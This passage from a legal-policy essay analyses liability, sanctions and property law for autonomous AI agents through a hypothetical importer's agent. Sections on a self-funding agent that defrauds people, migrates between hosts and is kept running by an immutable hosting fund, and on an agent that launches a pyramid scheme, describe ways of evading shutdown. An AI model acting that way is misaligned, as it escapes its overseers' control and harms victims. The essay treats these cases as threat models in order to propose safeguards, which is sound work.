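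If the agent pays an address belonging to Iran's central bank, OFAC can fine Daniel even if he had no idea, because it imposes civil penalties regardless of knowledge or intent (Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026, *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet*). The example is realistic because OFAC has listed two of the bank's addresses, which held about $344 million in Tether before the token's issuer froze it.

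Enzer and colleagues expect OFAC to look first at whoever funded the wallet, set the agent's limits or benefited from the payment. The company that supplied the wallet could also be liable if it signed the payment or failed to screen it, and so could a token issuer with the power to freeze the coins. Daniel's precautions would still matter, because when OFAC decides whether to punish a company, it considers the company's controls and whether it reported the mistake. If he had deliberately avoided checking his suppliers, he could also face criminal charges.

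Strict liability suits an importer who chooses to let software spend his money, because he is better placed than anyone else to check addresses against OFAC's list before each payment. It would be harsher on a consumer whose shopping assistant paid a sanctioned merchant, and in that case OFAC would do better to pursue the company that built the payment system.

Other laws depend on who counts as having acted. Perplexity, an AI company, offers an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users, and Amazon sued under the federal anti-hacking law. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted an order against Perplexity because the user, not the company, was probably accessing Amazon's computers. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person". They limited the ruling to the hacking statutes and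 left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other kinds of cases. In comments published with the article, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that an AI company could still be responsible if it gave its users enough help, but that nobody knows how much is enough.

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed somebody may not avoid responsibility by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316 created this rule, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which according to Baker Botts has been in force since January 2026.

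The law only removes a defence. It does not make anyone liable, and defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability. Daniel could not say "the agent did it", but he could say that nobody could have predicted what it would do, which may amount to much the same argument. That argument becomes more plausible the more independent the agent is. A court that wants the statute to have any effect should ask whether Daniel could have foreseen the general kind of harm, such as payments to the wrong people, rather than the exact steps the agent took.

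### An agent that pays its own hosting

Now suppose Daniel puts the agent in a sealed processor that generates the wallet's key and hides it even from him. He tells the agent to sell services online and pay its hosting bills from what it earns. Then he loses interest, and a year later the agent starts defrauding people.

The agent still runs on somebody's machine. The hosting company may not know who Daniel is, but it can turn off its own server, and a court can order it to. The main practical risk is that the agent moves to another company's server first. AI companies already test whether models can copy themselves elsewhere, and Marino and Juels note that some of these tests check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet, because a copy has to pay for its computing power. A government trying to stop such an agent would need help from hosting companies in many countries.

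Turning off the server might also destroy the money. If the only key is inside the processor, wiping the machine would leave the coins visible on the blockchain but impossible to spend. Investigators who wanted to compensate victims would have to get the key out first, and the processor's makers designed it to prevent that. They would have an easier time with a token such as Tether, which its issuer can freeze.

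If the Perplexity ruling means that an agent is only a tool and that its user is the person who accesses a computer, then an agent with no user might break into a bank's computers without anybody having accessed them. The judges were not considering such a case, but the gap could matter for the deletion warrants that the FBI used against malicious software, because those require probable cause that somebody committed a computer crime. The FBI could probably rely on Daniel's launch of the agent if he had expected it to break into computers. If he had told it only to earn money honestly, the legal basis for a warrant would be much less certain, and Congress should fix that before anybody needs one.

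Daniel is in a worse position than Anna because her mixer ran only when other people used it, while his agent chose its own victims, as Robert Morris's 1988 worm did. But Morris meant to get into other people's computers, and Daniel may have meant no harm. A civil suit for negligence fits Daniel's conduct better than a criminal charge, because launching an agent with no way to stop it may be careless even if the maker means well. AB 316 would help the victims by preventing him from blaming the agent.

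### Whether owning the server and coins closes the Fifth Circuit's gap

Property law still reaches some of what an independent agent uses. *Van Loon* protected the Tornado Cash pools because nobody owned them or could ever control them. But an AI agent needs a server, which has an owner who can unplug it, and coins, which anyone with the key can spend. Even if Daniel has abandoned the coins, somebody could later take possession of them, and Willett's definition of property includes whatever "may be" owned. OFAC's first obstacle in *Van Loon* is therefore much smaller for AI agents.

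But IEEPA also requires a foreign country or national to have an interest in the property. If Daniel is American, the server is in Virginia and he has abandoned the wallet, it is hard to name a foreigner with such an interest. The executive orders used against Tornado Cash pose a further problem because they block the property of a listed person. An agent that is only a tool is not a person, so OFAC would have nobody to list.

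The government could answer that courts have read "interest" very broadly. In the *Holy Land* case, Hamas had an interest in a charity's money because it stood to receive the proceeds. By the same reasoning, North Korea would have an interest in the wallet of an agent that sent it the profits, even if no North Korean could give the agent orders. So would a foreign founder who kept some right to the money. But it would go too far to say that a foreign hosting company has an interest in an agent's whole wallet because it hopes to collect next month's rent, just as a landlord doesn't have an interest in all his tenant's savings.

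OFAC's power therefore fits an agent that works for a foreign enemy better than one that works for nobody. J.P. Koning's complaint that makers can escape sanctions by giving up control partly applies here, since Daniel's departure removes the most obvious person to list. The consequences are less serious than for a mixer, though, because the government can order an American host to shut the agent down without using IEEPA. If the agent moves abroad, OFAC can list a foreign host that knowingly supports the agent's attacks. The host is a foreign company with its own property, so both of IEEPA's requirements are easy to meet.

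### Treating an agent like a ship

Some researchers propose giving the agent itself a legal identity. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo and colleagues (2025) worry that when an ownerless agent harms someone, courts will find no person to hold responsible. They suggest that the law could grant such an agent a limited form of personhood, so that courts had a defendant they could always punish, much as maritime law lets a victim sue the ship itself. This would not imply that the agent was conscious. They note that a legal system can treat a river as a person without claiming that it has a mind.

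A lawsuit against a ship works only because the court holds the ship. Suing an AI agent in the same way would achieve nothing unless the court had the agent's server or the key to its wallet, and a court that had either could act without treating the agent as a legal person. American courts regularly hear cases against sums of money without treating the money as a legal person.

Legal personhood would be more useful if it required a deposit. A legislature could require every independent agent to register and leave money with a bank or a court, and forbid hosting companies to serve agents that had not done so. Victims would then have money to claim, and OFAC would have a name to list, as it would with a company that had no members. But most of the benefit would come from the deposit and the hosting ban, and a law could impose both without making the agent a legal person, by requiring the host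 to collect the deposit.

Several American states are moving the other way. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws against AI personhood, and Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved such a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, and covers bodies of water and astronomical objects as well. *H. B. No. 469*, introduced in the Ohio General Assembly's 2025–26 session, would also declare AI systems "nonsentient".

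The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that these laws are premature and permanently settle whether machines are conscious. It is fair to call a bill like Ohio's premature, since legislators cannot determine consciousness by vote, but these laws are not permanent because a later legislature can repeal them.

Utah's law defines personhood as legal rights *and obligations*, so it seems to exclude the limited version that Leibo and colleagues want as well as any claim that AI deserves rights. It would not stop anyone from suing Daniel or seizing the server, and it would not bind Congress, which could still create a federal procedure for cases against agents. These laws therefore remove little that a government needs, and they support the principle behind AB 316 that people should not be able to escape blame by shifting it to their software.

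### Published weights

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, change it and turn it into an agent. Lawfare reported that the day after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model anyone could download. If Commerce had sent Z.ai the same letter a week later, the company could have taken down its download page but could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

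Unlike with the self-funding agent, the government can easily find a person, property or a foreign interest here, because Z.ai is a foreign company that presumably holds rights in its model. OFAC could list the company and forbid Americans to pay it. This would not remove copies already downloaded, and using a free copy may involve no further dealings with Z.ai. IEEPA's exemption for informational materials and the export rules' exception for published software might also protect downloads.

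Seizure is impractical. A court can take any one copy, because each sits on a computer that someone owns, but there may be hundreds of thousands of copies, and most of the owners have done nothing wrong. The deletion warrants used against the PlugX malware do not suit this case, because the owners of the infected computers were victims, while people who download a model want to keep it. Shutdown duties do not work either, as California's lawmakers accepted when they limited theirs to copies the developer controls.

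In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The obvious ones are the sites that distribute weights and the cloud companies that rent out the chips needed to run the largest models. A rule for cloud companies would not affect people who own suitable hardware, but it would cover many who want to run thousands of agents at once. It would become less effective as smaller models became more capable.

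AB 316 applies to both the company that developed a model and a user who modified it. A victim would still have to show that the developer's choices caused the harm. That would be hard if the user had removed the model's safeguards, and easier if the developer had released it knowing that people could remove them in an afternoon.

### Whether weights and AI output are speech

A ban on publishing weights would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights differ from source code because they mainly serve as instructions for machines, while programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that no human writes the weights or can read them. It compares AI models to tools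 for producing speech, which the First Amendment protects less strongly than speech itself. On this view, courts should apply intermediate scrutiny to a safety law and would probably uphold it.

Experts can learn something from a model's weights, much as cryptographers learn from source code, so the claim that nobody can read weights is too strong. The same article mentions that leading experts spent months starting to work out what happens inside a medium-sized model. Under Krause's five-factor test, a developer who published a model for researchers to study would have a better case than one who published it only for people to use.

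Another Lawfare article takes the opposite view, that language models are "pure speech" because developers build them out of human expression. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, and few safety laws would survive. But the same reasoning would cover a machine that sorts letters, which handles only human expression, even though a safety rule for the machine doesn't restrict anyone's letters. Intermediate scrutiny is the better standard because a law can target what a model enables people to do without depending on any message in its weights.

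The form of the law would matter too. A requirement to get a licence before publishing weights resembles the encryption rules that the judges rejected in *Bernstein*. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. This is sensible because clear standards, deadlines and quick access to a court would make a licensing system fairer even if judges later decided that it didn't restrict speech.

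Whether a model's output counts as speech is a separate issue, which courts have mostly avoided. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her fourteen-year-old son took his own life. The company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbot wrote. In 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but declined to rule so early in the case that the chatbot's words were speech. FIRE, a free speech group, argued in a brief that her decision broke with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

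A Georgia judge decided the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025 without ruling on whether a chatbot speaks. A radio host had sued because ChatGPT falsely described him as an embezzler. The judge applied the ordinary rules and ruled for OpenAI, partly because the host could not show the degree of fault that the First Amendment requires when a public figure sues. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over false statements by its AI. OpenAI has raised the First Amendment as a defence in a federal case about a shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, so that case may produce a more direct ruling.

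When an agent has no operator, it is harder to say who is speaking, because there is no company to treat as the speaker. Dobson Santiago's *The Listener's First Amendment* avoids this problem by starting from the reader's rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Americans who wanted to read it had good free speech claims, although the foreign governments that sent it had doubtful ones. By the same reasoning, people who wanted to read an ownerless agent's political newsletter could challenge a law that banned it, even though the agent has no rights.

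This argument is persuasive for a newsletter, but it would protect little of what makes such an agent dangerous. Breaking into a database or sending money to Iran is not speech, whether a person or software does it. A government could turn off a server because the agent was committing fraud, even if that also ended the newsletter, for the same reason that New York could close a bookshop because of prostitution on its premises.

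### Money in an immutable contract

Daniel could make his agent much harder to stop by keeping its money separate from it. Suppose he locks $10 million in an immutable contract that pays $1,000 a day towards hosting any running copy of the agent. The money would last for more than 27 years. If police seized one server, the contract would still pay for another, so other people would have a reason to start the agent again.

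Under *Van Loon*, OFAC could not block the contract, because nobody can change it or exclude anyone from it. The $10 million is a better test of the ruling, because a Tornado Cash user with a valid note can withdraw her deposit, but nobody can withdraw money from Daniel's fund. Read literally, Willett's requirement of dominion would mean that the money stopped being property when Daniel locked it up and became property again each time the contract paid out. A court would surely look for a way to avoid that result. The English approach provides one, because a coin paid to one host can't also be paid to another, whoever controls the fund.

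The foreign interest might be easier to find here than with the self-funding agent. A foreign company already hosting a copy would stand to receive the next payment, somewhat as Hamas stood to receive the charity's money. OFAC could reasonably argue that the company has an interest in the payments due to it, but would have only a weak argument that this interest extends to the rest of the fund.

Gatekeepers would still be a better target than the contract. If the fund were in Tether or USDC, the issuer could freeze it inside the contract, and unlike a freeze on a Tornado Cash pool, this would not trap innocent people's deposits. If the fund were in Ether, Congress could forbid hosts to accept money from the contract's address. The blockchain is public, so anyone could see which addresses the contract had paid. Some hosts would hide the payments with a mixer or operate from countries that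 ignored the ban, but a large AI model needs expensive machines, and the companies that own them would risk heavy losses by breaking it.

Marino and Juels discuss a related danger, in which the agent writes the contract itself. In their example, an operator tells an agent to increase its holdings of cryptocurrency, and the agent launches an automated pyramid scheme. Turning off the agent would not end the scheme, because the contract would keep accepting victims' money. They suggest research on kill switches for contracts that agents deploy, tests of a model's blockchain abilities before release, and fraud detection adapted to spot agents' transactions.

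A kill switch would help most against mistakes. The companies that supply agents with tools for writing contracts could include one by default, so that an honest operator could undo what an agent had done. But an agent that can program could write a contract without those tools, so the switch would not stop a determined criminal or an agent that had escaped its operator's control. Testing models before release could help in those cases, because a developer who learns that a model can do this can still keep the weights private.

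Fraud detection needs no cooperation from the agent or its maker. Marino and Juels warn that an agent's transactions may be hard to tell from a person's, since the blockchain shows only addresses. An exchange or token issuer can refuse stolen money without knowing whether a person or an agent sent it. Investigators do need to know, because an agent has to run on a machine they can look for, while a person may be anywhere.
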